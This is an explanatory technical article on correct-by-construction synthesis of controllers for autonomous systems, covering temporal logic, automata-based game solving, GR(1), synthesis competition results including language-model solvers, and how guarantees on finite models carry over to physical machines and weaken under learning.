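# Correct-by-construction synthesis of autonomous systems and the limits of formal guarantees under learning

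## What does "correct by construction" mean?

Correct-by-construction synthesis is a method of designing controllers for autonomous machines, such as mobile robots, drones and self-driving cars. An engineer supplies a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, and a specification that formally states which behaviours are acceptable. An algorithm then computes a controller that meets the specification in that model, and the computation also serves as the proof that it does. The method belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical logic to specify, check and build hardware and software. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon have all used formal methods to check their own products. Over the past few decades, roboticists and control engineers have taken an interest in using them to build systems.

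### Testing, verification and synthesis

Testing means running a system in chosen situations and observing what happens. Each test checks only one situation, which is why the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that tests can reveal bugs but never show that none are left. The claim is slightly too strong, as Dijkstra knew. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, trying them all proves it correct, though this isn't possible for a car in traffic, whose inputs can't all be listed.

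The worst faults also tend to arise from interactions between components that work well separately. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car with a path planner, a steering controller and a safety system. The controller turned the wheels more slowly at low speed to protect the steering mechanism, and the safety system braked hard when the car strayed from its path and came too near an obstacle. On a tight turn into traffic, facing a concrete barrier, the car could not steer fast enough to follow the path, so it drifted towards the barrier and the safety system braked. The lower speed slowed the steering further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. An unlucky choice of parameters caused the fault, which only a particular kind of corner exposed.

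Verification covers all situations in the model. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists its three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the environment, and the property to check. The output is yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete run in which the property fails. Somebody still has to design the system first and repair it after each counterexample.

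Synthesis removes that loop. It takes a model in which the choice of actions is still open and produces either a strategy that meets the specification in every run or evidence that no such strategy exists. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024) make the same distinction in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, where verification takes a closed loop, meaning the system with its controller already in place, while synthesis takes an open system and closes the loop itself. The human effort moves to writing the model and the specification.

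### Models and controllers

Suppose a robot shares a corridor with a cart that people push around as they please. We can model this by dividing the corridor into cells. Each state is a pair consisting of the robot's cell and the cart's cell, and the robot's actions are to move left, move right or wait. This model is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists which states can follow which under each action, one or more initial states, and labels that mark the basic facts true in each state. This example needs only two labels. The label "collision" marks states in which the robot and cart share a cell, and "charger" marks states in which the robot is at its charging point.

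The robot does not control the cart, so one action can lead to several next states, one for each thing the cart might do. This non-determinism does not include how likely each outcome is, and a controller has to work for all of them. A run is an infinite path through the states, and the specification is checked against the sequence of labels along that path.

A controller is a rule that picks the next action from the history of states. Some controllers need no memory. For example, a car at a traffic light can decide what to do from the current colour alone. At an intersection with stop signs, it must remember how many cars arrived before it, which requires only finite memory.

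If the designer knows how likely each outcome is, the model becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), a transition system in which each action leads to the next state with given probabilities. Unlike a plain transition system, an MDP can include, for example, the fact that the cart stays put nine times in ten. Researchers usually call a controller in an MDP a policy, and they use the same word for a controller learned from data.

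### Saying what the system must do

Requirements come in two basic kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a robot hitting a cart. Any violation occurs within finitely many steps, so it can be found in a finite log. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite log can refute it because the good thing might still happen later.

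Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into use as a specification language in 1977, can express both. Its formulas are true or false of infinite sequences of states. Besides the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (⇒), it has operators for time:

- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
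- p U q ("until"): q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before it.

"Next" and "until" are the primitive ones. F p is short for "true U p", and G p for "¬F ¬p", it is never the case that p fails. For the robot in the corridor, a reasonable first specification is

G ¬collision ∧ G F charger

The formula means that the robot never collides and is at the charger infinitely often. F charger alone would be satisfied by a single visit. Putting G in front requires that, at every moment, another moment at the charger is still to come. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses the same pattern for a robot that must keep returning to survey a kitchen and to recharge.

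A robot that drives to the charger and never leaves satisfies the second half of this formula, because it is at the charger at every later moment. The formula also sets no deadline, so the gaps between visits may grow without limit and outlast any real battery. Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous signals, lets the designer set deadlines by attaching time intervals to the operators.

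If the model allows the cart to stand on the charging point forever, no controller can meet the specification, and an algorithm that solves the problem fully will report this. The designer can then add the assumption that the cart is away from the charger infinitely often, and ask for a controller that succeeds whenever the assumption holds. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use a similar assumption in one of their examples. Their robot must visit one region infinitely often and go to another whenever it receives a "park" signal, assuming that the signal is absent infinitely often. Without this assumption, the signal could stay on forever, which could make it hard or impossible to meet both requirements.

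### The form of every guarantee

Every guarantee of this kind depends on assumptions like the one about the cart. If the world behaves as the model allows, then every run satisfies the specification. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes this as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M satisfies property P in environment E. Yin and colleagues distinguish versions of the guarantee by the type of model. If every action has exactly one outcome, the guarantee covers the single run that the plan produces. In a non-deterministic model, it covers every run that the environment could bring about. In a probabilistic model, the guarantee is usually that the specification holds with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the small chance of failure that the designer accepts.

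People easily forget that the guarantee is conditional. For example, researchers produced machine-checked proofs that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. In *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) found over 8,300 web pages that mention seL4 next to terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explains in its FAQ that the proofs promise no such thing. They argue that a proof is a deductive statement about a formal model, while the security or safety of a machine is an empirical matter. Observing the machine can never refute a sound proof, but it can show that the formal model doesn't match the machine.

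A system proved correct can still misbehave if the model used in the proof is wrong. Murray and van Oorschot's example is row-hammer, an attack that changes the contents of one memory cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours. Proofs about software assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. On a machine open to row-hammer this assumption is false, so the computer can misbehave even though the proof is valid. Designers can protect themselves by including more environment behaviours in the model than can really occur. But Seshia and colleagues warn that in a setting as open as city traffic, this produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. A synthesis algorithm given the same model may find no design that meets the specification.

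The guarantee can also fall short because the specification doesn't capture what the designer intended. In the corridor model, "collision" marks the states in which robot and cart share a cell. If they stand in neighbouring cells and swap places in one step, they never share a cell, so a controller could drive the robot head-on into the cart and still satisfy the formula. The seL4 developers similarly concede that users may have expectations of the kernel that none of the proved properties capture. Understanding what a theorem guarantees also takes work. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

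The running code must also satisfy the assumptions used to prove the design correct. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe Alice, a driverless car that the California Institute of Technology entered in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest run by a US military research agency. The organisers could send the car emergency commands to pause, to run again, or to shut down for good. A model checker, a program that searches a model exhaustively, found a run in which the car's software did not change state after a command. The proof succeeded once the team added assumptions, including that the software receives every command and runs at least once for each. The actual code did not guarantee this, because it only looked up the current command at the start of each cycle. A "pause" followed immediately by a "run" could be missed, and the car would not have stopped. Writing down the assumptions showed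 the team what to fix, and they rewrote the code to put commands in a queue and handle them one by one.

The list of assumptions can be short enough to inspect. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code (on one common type of processor), about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and a few other items. The original proof removed the need to examine 7,500 lines of C by hand. This greatly narrows where people have to look for errors, but they still have to check the assumptions.

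A method is sound if everything it proves is true of the model, and complete if it can prove everything that is true of the model. For synthesis, completeness means finding a controller whenever one exists. The standard algorithm for LTL is both sound and complete for finite models in which each action has one outcome (the next section explains how it works). Other methods are faster but incomplete. Tumova and colleagues describe one that replaces the logic with a smooth approximation and improves a trajectory step by step. Any trajectory it certifies satisfies the specification, but the search can get stuck and miss one that exists. When a method finds nothing, the specification may be impossible to meet, the model may be too pessimistic, or the search may have missed a solution. Only a complete method can establish that no controller exists, and even then only in the model.

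### Where learning comes in

In the setting described so far, a person writes the model and the specification, an algorithm derives the controller, and the controller receives the system's exact current state. In many autonomous systems, a learned component, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data, supplies at least one of the model, specification, controller and state estimate.

The model of the environment may be learned. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic, and they describe building models of human drivers from driving-simulator experiments. Whether the condition "if the world behaves as the model allows" holds then depends on the amount and quality of the data. They therefore want the model to include the uncertainty in its learned parameters, so that the proof must account for it.

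The policy may be learned, typically as a neural network trained by trial and error or from demonstrations. Unlike synthesis, training does not produce a proof that the policy meets the specification, even though the model and the specification can both be correct. Someone has to supply that proof afterwards or put a safeguard around the network. If the network keeps learning in use, a proof about last month's version may not apply to today's.

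When perception is learned, correctness is hard even to define. No one has a formula that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for designing and analysing systems with learned components, describes writing a formal specification for a perception component as "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The toolkit instead checks a requirement on the whole closed loop, for instance that the car keeps its distance from other objects. But a controller synthesised on the assumption that its state is known must act on a network's estimate of that state, so its guarantee also depends on the estimate being close enough to the truth.

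Finally, the specification may be learned. Some researchers have inferred LTL formulas from examples of good and bad behaviour, and others use language models to translate English instructions into logic. A controller can be proved to satisfy the learned formula and still behave wrongly if the formula doesn't match what people wanted.

Wing proposes adding the data to the notation, writing D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for both the data used to build the learned system M and the data it will meet in use. The property needs to hold only for the real-world data distributions the system is meant for. Someone has to describe these distributions in advance, and Wing asks how anyone could trust the description when it may rest on the same assumptions used to build M. Older verification had the same difficulty with E and P, which people also had to take as correct. For D, she suggests statistical checks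 that are independent of the proof, or starting from a description small enough to inspect by hand and refining it. Seshia and colleagues suggest having the system monitor its assumptions while it runs, which works only for assumptions its sensors can check. How much of a guarantee survives therefore depends on which of its conditions learning has put in doubt, whether that is the account of the environment, the link between the controller and its proof, the controller's knowledge of its own state, or the statement of what people wanted.

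## How is a controller computed from a specification?

If every action has exactly one outcome, a controller is a fixed sequence of actions, found by searching for a suitable path through a graph. If something outside the robot's control can also move, the problem becomes a game, and the algorithm must find a strategy that wins against everything the opponent might do. Both computations usually start by translating the specification into an automaton, an abstract machine that follows a run step by step and tracks what the specification still requires.

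### Planning when nothing interferes

A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, some of which are accepting. It processes an infinite sequence of labels one at a time and updates its state after each. It accepts the sequence if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often. An algorithm can convert any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula.

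An automaton with two states is enough for the corridor robot's specification, G ¬collision ∧ G F charger. It goes to the state "charged" whenever the current label includes "charger", and to the state "waiting" otherwise. Only "charged" is accepting. The automaton has no move on a label that includes "collision", so a run with a collision stops there and can't be accepted.

The next step, as Tumova and colleagues describe it, is to combine the transition system and the automaton into a product. Each state of the product pairs a state of the model with a state of the automaton, and a transition exists only where both can move together. A path through the product therefore describes something the robot can do and records its progress on the specification. A graph search then looks for a lasso, a finite path leading into a cycle that contains an accepting state. If the corridor has four cells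 in a row, with the charger in cell 1, the cart locked in place in cell 4 and the robot starting in cell 3, the path runs from cell 3 through cell 2 to cell 1, and the cycle consists of staying there.

The controller is the sequence of actions along the lasso. The robot follows the path once and then repeats the cycle forever. Because the product is finite, any accepting run must keep returning to some accepting state, so a lasso exists whenever an accepting run does. If the search finds none, no controller can meet the specification in this model.

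The same search can look for the best cycle instead of any cycle. Tumova and colleagues mention a 2011 method that gives each transition a weight and minimises the largest total weight between two visits to a base station. This limits the gaps between visits, which G F charger alone does not. The main computational burden is the automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula, although in practice it is usually much smaller than that.

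### The robot and the cart on four cells

Now suppose people can push the cart again. A fixed plan no longer works, because the robot's best move depends on where the cart goes. Unlike in the earlier corridor model, the robot and cart take turns. The cart stays or moves one cell, then the robot sees what the cart did and stays or moves one cell itself. The robot loses if they ever share a cell.

In state (r, c), the robot is in cell r and the cart is in cell c. Of the 16 states, 12 are free of collisions. To find the states from which the robot can win, the algorithm starts with these 12 and deletes states in rounds. A state stays in the set only if, for every move the cart can make, the robot survives the move and has a reply that leads to a state still in the set. The algorithm stops when a round deletes nothing.

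In a straight corridor, the first round deletes the six states in which the robot and cart are neighbours, because the cart can move onto the robot. The second round deletes (1, 3) and its mirror image, (4, 2). In (1, 3), the cart can move to cell 2, and the robot in cell 1 must then either drive into it or stay beside it, in a state the first round has already deleted. In each of the four remaining states, the cart is in an end cell and can move inwards to cell 2 or 3. No remaining state has the cart in either of those cells, so the third round deletes all four, and no controller can keep the robot safe from any starting position.

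If the cells form a ring, so that cells 1 and 4 are also neighbours, the first round deletes eight states and leaves the four in which the robot and cart are opposite each other. The robot can stay opposite the cart by moving clockwise when the cart does and staying still when the cart stays. The second round therefore deletes nothing, and the computation has found a controller that keeps the robot opposite the cart.

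| Round | Straight corridor | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Start | all 12 collision-free states | all 12 collision-free states |
| 1 | (1, 3), (1, 4), (2, 4), (3, 1), (4, 1), (4, 2) | (1, 3), (2, 4), (3, 1), (4, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 4), (2, 4), (3, 1), (4, 1) | unchanged |
| 3 | none | |

The same procedure solves every finite safety game. Let W₀ be the set of states that violate nothing yet, and let

Wₖ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wₖ : for every environment move from s, some reply leads into Wₖ }

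Every round but the last deletes at least one state, so the process ends after at most as many deletions as there are states. The final set is the winning region. It is a fixpoint, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged. From any state in the region, the robot always has a reply that keeps the state in the region, so it never collides. From any deleted state, the cart has a move that either causes a collision at once or leads, whatever the robot replies, to a collision or a state deleted in an earlier round. The cart can therefore force a collision in finitely many moves.

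Any reply that keeps the system inside the winning region is acceptable, so the region describes all the safe controllers at once. Engineers therefore also use it to build shields, which a later section covers.

The result depends on the movement rules as well as the map. If the robot and cart moved simultaneously on the ring, the robot could survive from all 12 states by always heading for the cell opposite the cart's current position, which the cart can't reach in one step.

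When the robot must reach a place rather than avoid one, the computation grows a set of states instead of shrinking it. It starts from the target states and repeatedly adds any state from which the robot can force a move into the set. Requirements such as G F charger combine growing sets with shrinking ones.

### The general problem and its cost

*SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes LTL synthesis as a game between a system and its environment. Each proposition in the formula belongs to one of the two players. At each step the players choose which of their own propositions are true, usually with the environment going first. The system wins if the resulting infinite sequence of choices satisfies the formula. A specification is realisable if the system has a winning strategy.

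One example specification requires the system to issue a grant exactly one step after each request, which takes a single bit of memory. A specification that instead requires the grant one step *before* each request is satisfiable, because some sequences of requests and grants meet it, but unrealisable, because the system would need information about future requests to meet it reliably.

A Büchi automaton may not be suitable for such a game. Some Büchi automata have several possible moves on the same label, and they accept a sequence if any series of choices works. For example, F G quiet requires that from some point on it is always quiet. Its automaton moves at some point to a state that permits no further noise. A planner searching for a single path can time this move because it knows the whole path. In a game, the opponent could wait for the move and then make noise.

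The game therefore needs a deterministic automaton, which has only one possible move for each label. No deterministic Büchi automaton exists for F G quiet, so solvers use a richer kind, usually a parity automaton. A parity automaton attaches a number to each state and, in one common convention, accepts a run if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Solving the game played on this automaton yields the controller.

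In 1957, before LTL existed, the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method of constructing circuits from logical specifications, where each circuit turns an endless stream of inputs into an endless stream of outputs. Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem in 1969 for specifications in a logic more expressive than LTL. They proved that one of the two players always has a winning strategy, that an algorithm can determine which player it is, and that the winner needs only finite memory. Without the guarantee of finite memory, an algorithm might show that a controller exists even though no real machine could store it.

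In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time. Some algorithm solves it in time of the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n (up to details in the exponent), and no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. This expression exceeds four billion at n = 5 and has 309 digits at n = 10. The standard construction turns the formula into a Büchi automaton and then makes the automaton deterministic, and each step can cause exponential growth. *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited use of synthesis in industry partly to its reputation for high complexity and partly to the lack of tools that scale to industrial designs.

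### A cheaper fragment: GR(1)

Most engineers don't need all of LTL. Many robot and hardware specifications have the form "if certain things keep happening in the environment, the system must keep achieving certain goals". The fragment called GR(1), for generalised reactivity of rank 1, covers these:

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) ⇒ (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ)

Each a is an assumption about the environment, each g is a goal, and all of them describe single states. The designer separately lists the initial states and the moves each side may make. Because the formula is already close to a condition on states, the solver can skip building the Büchi automaton.

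Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar published the algorithm in 2006. Let Pre(S) be the set of states from which the system can force the next state into S. For each goal gⱼ the algorithm computes a set Zⱼ:

Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [ (gⱼ ∧ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ Pre(X)) ]

The symbol μ means starting with no states and adding them until nothing changes, and ν means starting with all states and deleting them until nothing changes. A state qualifies if it satisfies any of the three parts in the bracket. The part gⱼ ∧ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁) covers states where the system has reached the current goal and can go on to the next, returning to the first goal after the last. Pre(Y) covers states from which the system can get closer to the current goal. The part ¬aᵢ ∧ Pre(X) lets the system wait as long as some assumption is false. The sets Zⱼ also start with all states and shrink, so the computation has three nested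 levels.

Suppose the charger is in cell 1 of the ring and, as suggested earlier for the corridor, assume that the cart is away from the charger infinitely often. To stay safe, the robot must keep opposite the cart, so it can be at the charger only when the cart is in cell 3. The state (4, 2) fails all three parts of the bracket and drops out, because the robot isn't at the charger, it can't force any progress since the cart may stay where it is, and the assumption is true since the cart is away from the charger. Then (1, 3) drops out, because the cart can move from cell 3 to cell 2 and force the robot back to (4, 2). Eventually no states are left, so the specification is unrealisable.

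The stronger assumption that the cart visits cell 3 infinitely often changes the result. In the three states where the robot is not at the charger, the cart is not in cell 3, so the robot may wait. All four states therefore remain, and the controller again keeps the robot opposite the cart.

Piterman and colleagues' algorithm takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of states. In a longer account from 2012, Roderick Bloem and colleagues reduced the effort to the square of that number, counted in symbolic steps, which are operations on whole sets of states at once. They applied the method to a bus arbiter, a hardware component that decides which device may use a shared connection. The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of variables in the specification, so GR(1) removes only one of the two exponentials. A controller can also satisfy the implication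 by making an assumption false instead of reaching the goals, a loophole discussed in the section on specifications.

### When no controller exists

Since one player always has a winning strategy, an unrealisable specification comes with a counterstrategy, a rule by which the environment can make the system fail whatever the system does. In the straight corridor, the counterstrategy is to always move the cart towards the robot. The cart needs at most one move to catch the robot from a state deleted in the first round, two from a state deleted in the second and three from a state deleted in the third. For the charger on the ring, the counterstrategy under the weaker assumption is to move the cart to cell 2 and leave it there. If the robot leaves cell 4, it lands next to the cart, which then moves onto it.

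A solver can write out a counterstrategy in the same form as a controller. Křetínský and colleagues' tool, for example, produces either one as a finite-state machine or a circuit. The user can then confirm that the task is impossible by using a model checker to verify that every run against the counterstrategy violates the specification.

A counterstrategy also helps diagnose the problem. In the charger example, it reveals the case where a cart is left beside the charger for good. The designer can assume that this never happens, or weaken the requirement. Tumova and colleagues also mention giving the robot additional skills, which changes the model instead of the formula. The solver can't choose between these options because it can't determine whether people in the building really will keep moving the cart.

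### What current solvers manage

Researchers compare solvers in SYNTCOMP, an annual reactive synthesis competition. To solve a specification, a solver must construct a controller or establish that none exists. The 2025 LTL synthesis track had 1,586 specifications. According to Schmitt and colleagues, the winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 and the runner-up, SemML, solved 1,295.

Křetínský and colleagues have since rebuilt SemML and rerun the 2025 collection, which they count as 1,585 specifications, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. The new version decided whether a controller exists for 1,412 of them. It completed the circuit task for 1,375, compared with 1,330 for the older tool Strix and 1,213 for ltlsynt. All the tools solved 924 specifications in under ten seconds, and none solved 128 within the time limit, so the differences between their totals come from the remaining few hundred.

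Much of SemML's speed comes from not building the whole automaton. The full parity automaton can be doubly exponential in size, but a winning strategy often visits only a small part of it. SemML alternates between building a little more of the automaton and checking whether the part built so far is enough to decide the game. Each state has a label describing what remains to be satisfied. A machine-learning model, trained only on synthetic data, uses these labels to estimate which states to explore next. A bad estimate slows the search but can't produce a wrong controller, because the game solver still has to establish that the strategy wins.

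Schmitt and colleagues gave learning a much larger role. They used reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, to write a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language, for each specification. If the model classified a specification as unrealisable, it had to write a counterstrategy instead. A model checker then examined the result. If it found a violation, the researchers returned the violating run to the reasoning model for repair, up to twice.

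OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467 (92 per cent) after two rounds of repair. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from the feedback, rising from 1,193 to 1,355. GPT-5.5 solved only 123 with its reasoning switched off.

GPT-5.5 leads the competition winner by 170 specifications but the rebuilt SemML by only about 90, and the time limits and hardware differ. The specifications are also public, so although the researchers removed names and comments, a model could still have been trained on some of the specifications or their solutions. That would make the score a poor predictor of performance on new specifications. It wouldn't affect the correctness of any circuit that passed the check, because the proof doesn't depend on where the circuit came from.

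Unlike the classical algorithms, this method is incomplete. Schmitt and colleagues also tried circuits with an adjustable parameter, such as the number of clients that a device serves. No algorithm can verify all such circuits for every value of the parameter, so they checked one value at a time, up to the largest in the competition. A circuit that passes is proven correct only for the values they checked.

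A model checker may pass a system that deadlocks, because a system that stops has no infinite runs and therefore none that violate the formula. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026), which tested language models on 433 realisable specifications from the same collection, guarded against this by adding a test that each proposed system was deterministic.

### Learned prophecies

A synthesised controller is computed for a particular model, so changing the model normally means solving the game again. In *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies*, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) use learning to avoid much of this repeated work while keeping the guarantee. They compute a universal safety controller from the specification alone. For each possible output, it gives a condition on the plant (the system under control), called a prophecy, under which that output is correct.

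Their running example is a scheduler that assigns incoming tasks to two processors:

G (task ⇒ X (assign₁ ∨ assign₂)) ∧ G ¬overload

Every task must go to one of two processors at the next step, and no task may go to a busy processor. In the first example plant, a processor is busy for exactly one step after it receives a task. Ordinary synthesis would typically find a controller that alternates between the processors, which is correct for that plant but may fail if tasks take longer. A universal controller instead contains a rule such as "processor 1 is allowed if the plant satisfies this condition".

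An earlier method by the same group computed the exact condition for every output. The conditions took the form of automata that describe all the relevant ways in which a plant's future can branch, and these were expensive to compute and hard for people to understand. The new method looks for a simpler condition that is good enough for plants like those it has seen. It goes through these steps:

1. Take an example plant and solve the safety game on it, by the same kind of deletion as in the robot-and-cart game.
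2. For each output, sort the plant's states into those where the output leads into the winning region and those where it doesn't.
3. Learn a short formula that is true of all the good states and false of all the bad ones. The formula is in computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL that can state what holds on all possible futures or on at least one.
4. Given a new plant, check the learned formulas against its states and build a controller from outputs whose formulas hold.
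5. Model-check this controller together with the new plant. If it fails, solve the game on the new plant, add the results to the examples and learn again.

For the scheduler, the learned condition is that the processor is not busy. The researchers also tried a plant that signals "busy" only once a processor is overloaded, which is too late. The learned controller is wrong for this plant, so the check in step 5 rejects it. Repeating the learning produced a different condition, which allows a task to go to one processor only if any overload at the next step could come only from the other processor.

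The method guarantees that the controller it finally returns satisfies the specification in the given plant, provided that some controller can. If the first controller passes the check, the check proves that it satisfies the specification. If it fails, the second controller relies on a solved game for that plant, and the learner must find formulas that agree with the solution at every state. The method never accepts a learned formula merely because it worked on earlier plants.

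In one experiment, a robot had to avoid obstacles on a square grid. The researchers learned the conditions from one 2×2 grid and reused them on larger grids, where the method was more than ten times faster than both ordinary synthesis and the exact universal method. On a benchmark about granting and cancelling requests, it was up to eight times faster than ordinary synthesis. Finkbeiner and colleagues claim this advantage only when the learned conditions are adequate for the new plant. When they aren't, the user must solve the full game and repeat the learning after the failed check. The method also handles only safety specifications, so it could keep the corridor robot away from the cart but could not ensure that it returns to its charger.

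## How does a guarantee on a finite model carry over to a physical machine?

The games in the previous section had finitely many states, but a physical machine has infinitely many because its position and speed vary continuously. To use the same algorithms, engineers build an abstraction, a simpler model (here a finite one) whose guarantees carry over to the machine.

The cells of the corridor are a simple abstraction, of a kind Yin and colleagues describe as typical where the machine's dynamics are not the main concern. Each connected region with the same labels becomes one state, and a separate low-level controller drives the robot from region to region. If the floor has straight-edged regions, algorithms can divide it into triangles and compute velocities that carry the robot from one triangle into the next. This approach doesn't work for a fast car, which can't stop at the edge of a cell,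 so the car's finite model has to include speed as well as position.

### From motion to cells

Suppose a car is driving at speed v straight toward a stationary obstacle a distance d away, and it can brake at a constant rate a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car travels v²/(2a) before it stops. It is safe when d is at least that distance, which is 10 m for a car moving at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s². We can compare this exact answer with the one from a finite model.

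The first step is to partition the state space, here into distance cells 5 m wide and three speed cells: stopped, moving at up to 5 m/s, and above 5 m/s up to 10 m/s. Once a second, the controller either brakes or holds the speed constant.

The second step is to work out which cells each action can lead to. Suppose a car in the faster speed cell is between 15 and 20 m away. If it brakes for one second, it slows by 5 m/s and travels between 2.5 and 7.5 m. It ends up between 7.5 and 17.5 m away, a range that overlaps three distance cells. The finite model therefore gives "brake" three possible outcomes, although a car with a known distance and speed has only one. As with the cart's moves, the synthesis algorithm looks for a controller that works for every outcome.

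The third step is to solve the game by deleting unsafe cells. A car less than 5 m from the obstacle in the slower speed cell may need 2.5 m to stop, so it could hit the obstacle, and the first round deletes this cell. A car 10 to 15 m away in the faster cell may end up in the deleted cell after braking, so the second round deletes that faster cell too. When the deletions stop, the model requires a distance of at least 5 m for speeds up to 5 m/s and at least 15 m for speeds up to 10 m/s.

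The last step turns the result into a controller for the real car. The controller measures d and v, looks up the cell that contains them, and applies the action stored there.

The model rejects a car that is 12 m away at 10 m/s, although it could stop with 2 m to spare. Over-approximating the moves makes the winning region smaller, but it never adds an unsafe state. It also makes the method incomplete, because a failure to find a controller may mean only that the cells are too large.

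Over-approximation is often unavoidable. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) explain in *Safety-Critical Systems* that algorithms can compute the reachable states exactly only for restricted classes of systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, such as those whose only continuous variables are clocks. They also warn that a simulation records states only at separate moments and that anything could happen in between. An abstraction has the same problem if it covers only the states at the end of each step. This is harmless for the car, which never reverses and so can't pass through the obstacle and be clear of it a second later. But a model of a drone flying past a pole must include everywhere the drone could be during the step.

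### Simulation relations

Mitra and colleagues call a model B an abstraction of a system A if every execution of A is also an execution of B. If B never reaches an unsafe state, neither does A. To prove that B is an abstraction of A without comparing whole executions, engineers use a simulation relation. The relation pairs states of A with states of B so that, from any pair, each move of A has a matching move of B that leads to another pair.

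Synthesis needs a stronger relation, because the controller can choose its moves and the environment can't be relied on to cooperate. An alternating simulation relation between machine states and cells has three requirements:

- Every initial state of the machine is related to an initial cell.
- A state and a cell that are related have the same labels.
- If a state x is related to a cell q, then for every action available in q the machine has an input at x such that, whatever the environment does, the next state is related to one of the cells the model lists as outcomes of that action.

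Induction shows that the guarantee carries over. The machine starts in a state related to an initial cell. At each step, the synthesised controller picks an action for the current cell, and the machine applies the matching input. The third requirement ensures that the next state is related to a cell from which the controller is already known to win. The machine therefore produces a sequence of labels that the controlled finite model can also produce, and every such sequence satisfies the specification.

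Because of the second requirement, engineers must either split a cell that lies partly inside a forbidden region or treat the whole cell as forbidden.

In general, the matching input could depend on the machine's exact state. Yin and colleagues also list feedback refinement relations, in which the machine applies the same input as the model, so the controller needs to know only the current cell. In the car example, "brake" means the same thing throughout a cell.

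### Disturbances and a wet road

No controller could guarantee anything if disturbances were unlimited, so the designer assumes a bound on them, such as a maximum wind speed or a minimum grip on the road. The controller must then satisfy the specification for every disturbance within that bound.

Suppose braking is 5 m/s² in the model but only 3 m/s² on the wet road. The stopping distance from 10 m/s is then 16.7 m instead of 10 m. A car that starts 12 m from the obstacle and brakes at once will hit it at √(10² − 2 · 3 · 12), or about 5.3 m/s. The proof that the car would stop in time is still valid for the model, but its conclusion is false for the real car at any starting distance from 10 m up to 16.7 m.

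The designer can instead assume that braking lies anywhere between 3 and 5 m/s². With the cells used above, a moving car then has no solution. A car at 10 m/s may still be doing 7 m/s after a second of braking, which is in the same speed cell. In the finite model, the car could therefore brake forever without slowing down, so the algorithm deletes every cell in which the car is moving. Halving the width of the speed cells fixes this, because each second of braking then takes the car to a lower cell. The new model requires 30 m for speeds at or just below 10 m/s, even though 16.7 m would be enough.

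Tumova and colleagues describe the same dilemma for an underwater robot in ocean currents. An overly cautious bound may make every plan infeasible, and an overly optimistic one could lead to catastrophic failure. They compute the largest disturbance for which some controller can still meet the specification, along with that controller. The operator can then compare this limit with the current conditions before launching the robot. For the car 12 m away at 10 m/s, the corresponding limit is v²/(2d), or about 4.2 m/s² of braking, and someone still has to find out whether the road allows that much. A later section on learning covers the case where the model of the machine's motion is learned, which makes the bound an estimate from data too.

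### The cost of a grid

The car's model divides each of its two variables into 100 intervals, which gives 10,000 cells. A drone needs at least six variables, three for position and three for velocity, so the same division gives 100⁶ = 10¹² cells. Storing one bit per cell would take 125 gigabytes, not counting the moves between cells. Halving the interval width for all six variables would multiply the number of cells by 64. Yin and colleagues identify this exponential growth as the main challenge for methods based on finite models.

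One remedy is receding-horizon synthesis, which avoids solving the whole problem at once. The controller plans over a short horizon, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again from the new state. Yin and colleagues warn that this can be short-sighted and leave the machine with no feasible plan. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s might be 11 m from the obstacle and plan only one second ahead. Holding its speed looks acceptable because it would end the second 1 m from the obstacle, but by then it couldn't stop in time. Braking at once would have stopped it with 1 m to spare.

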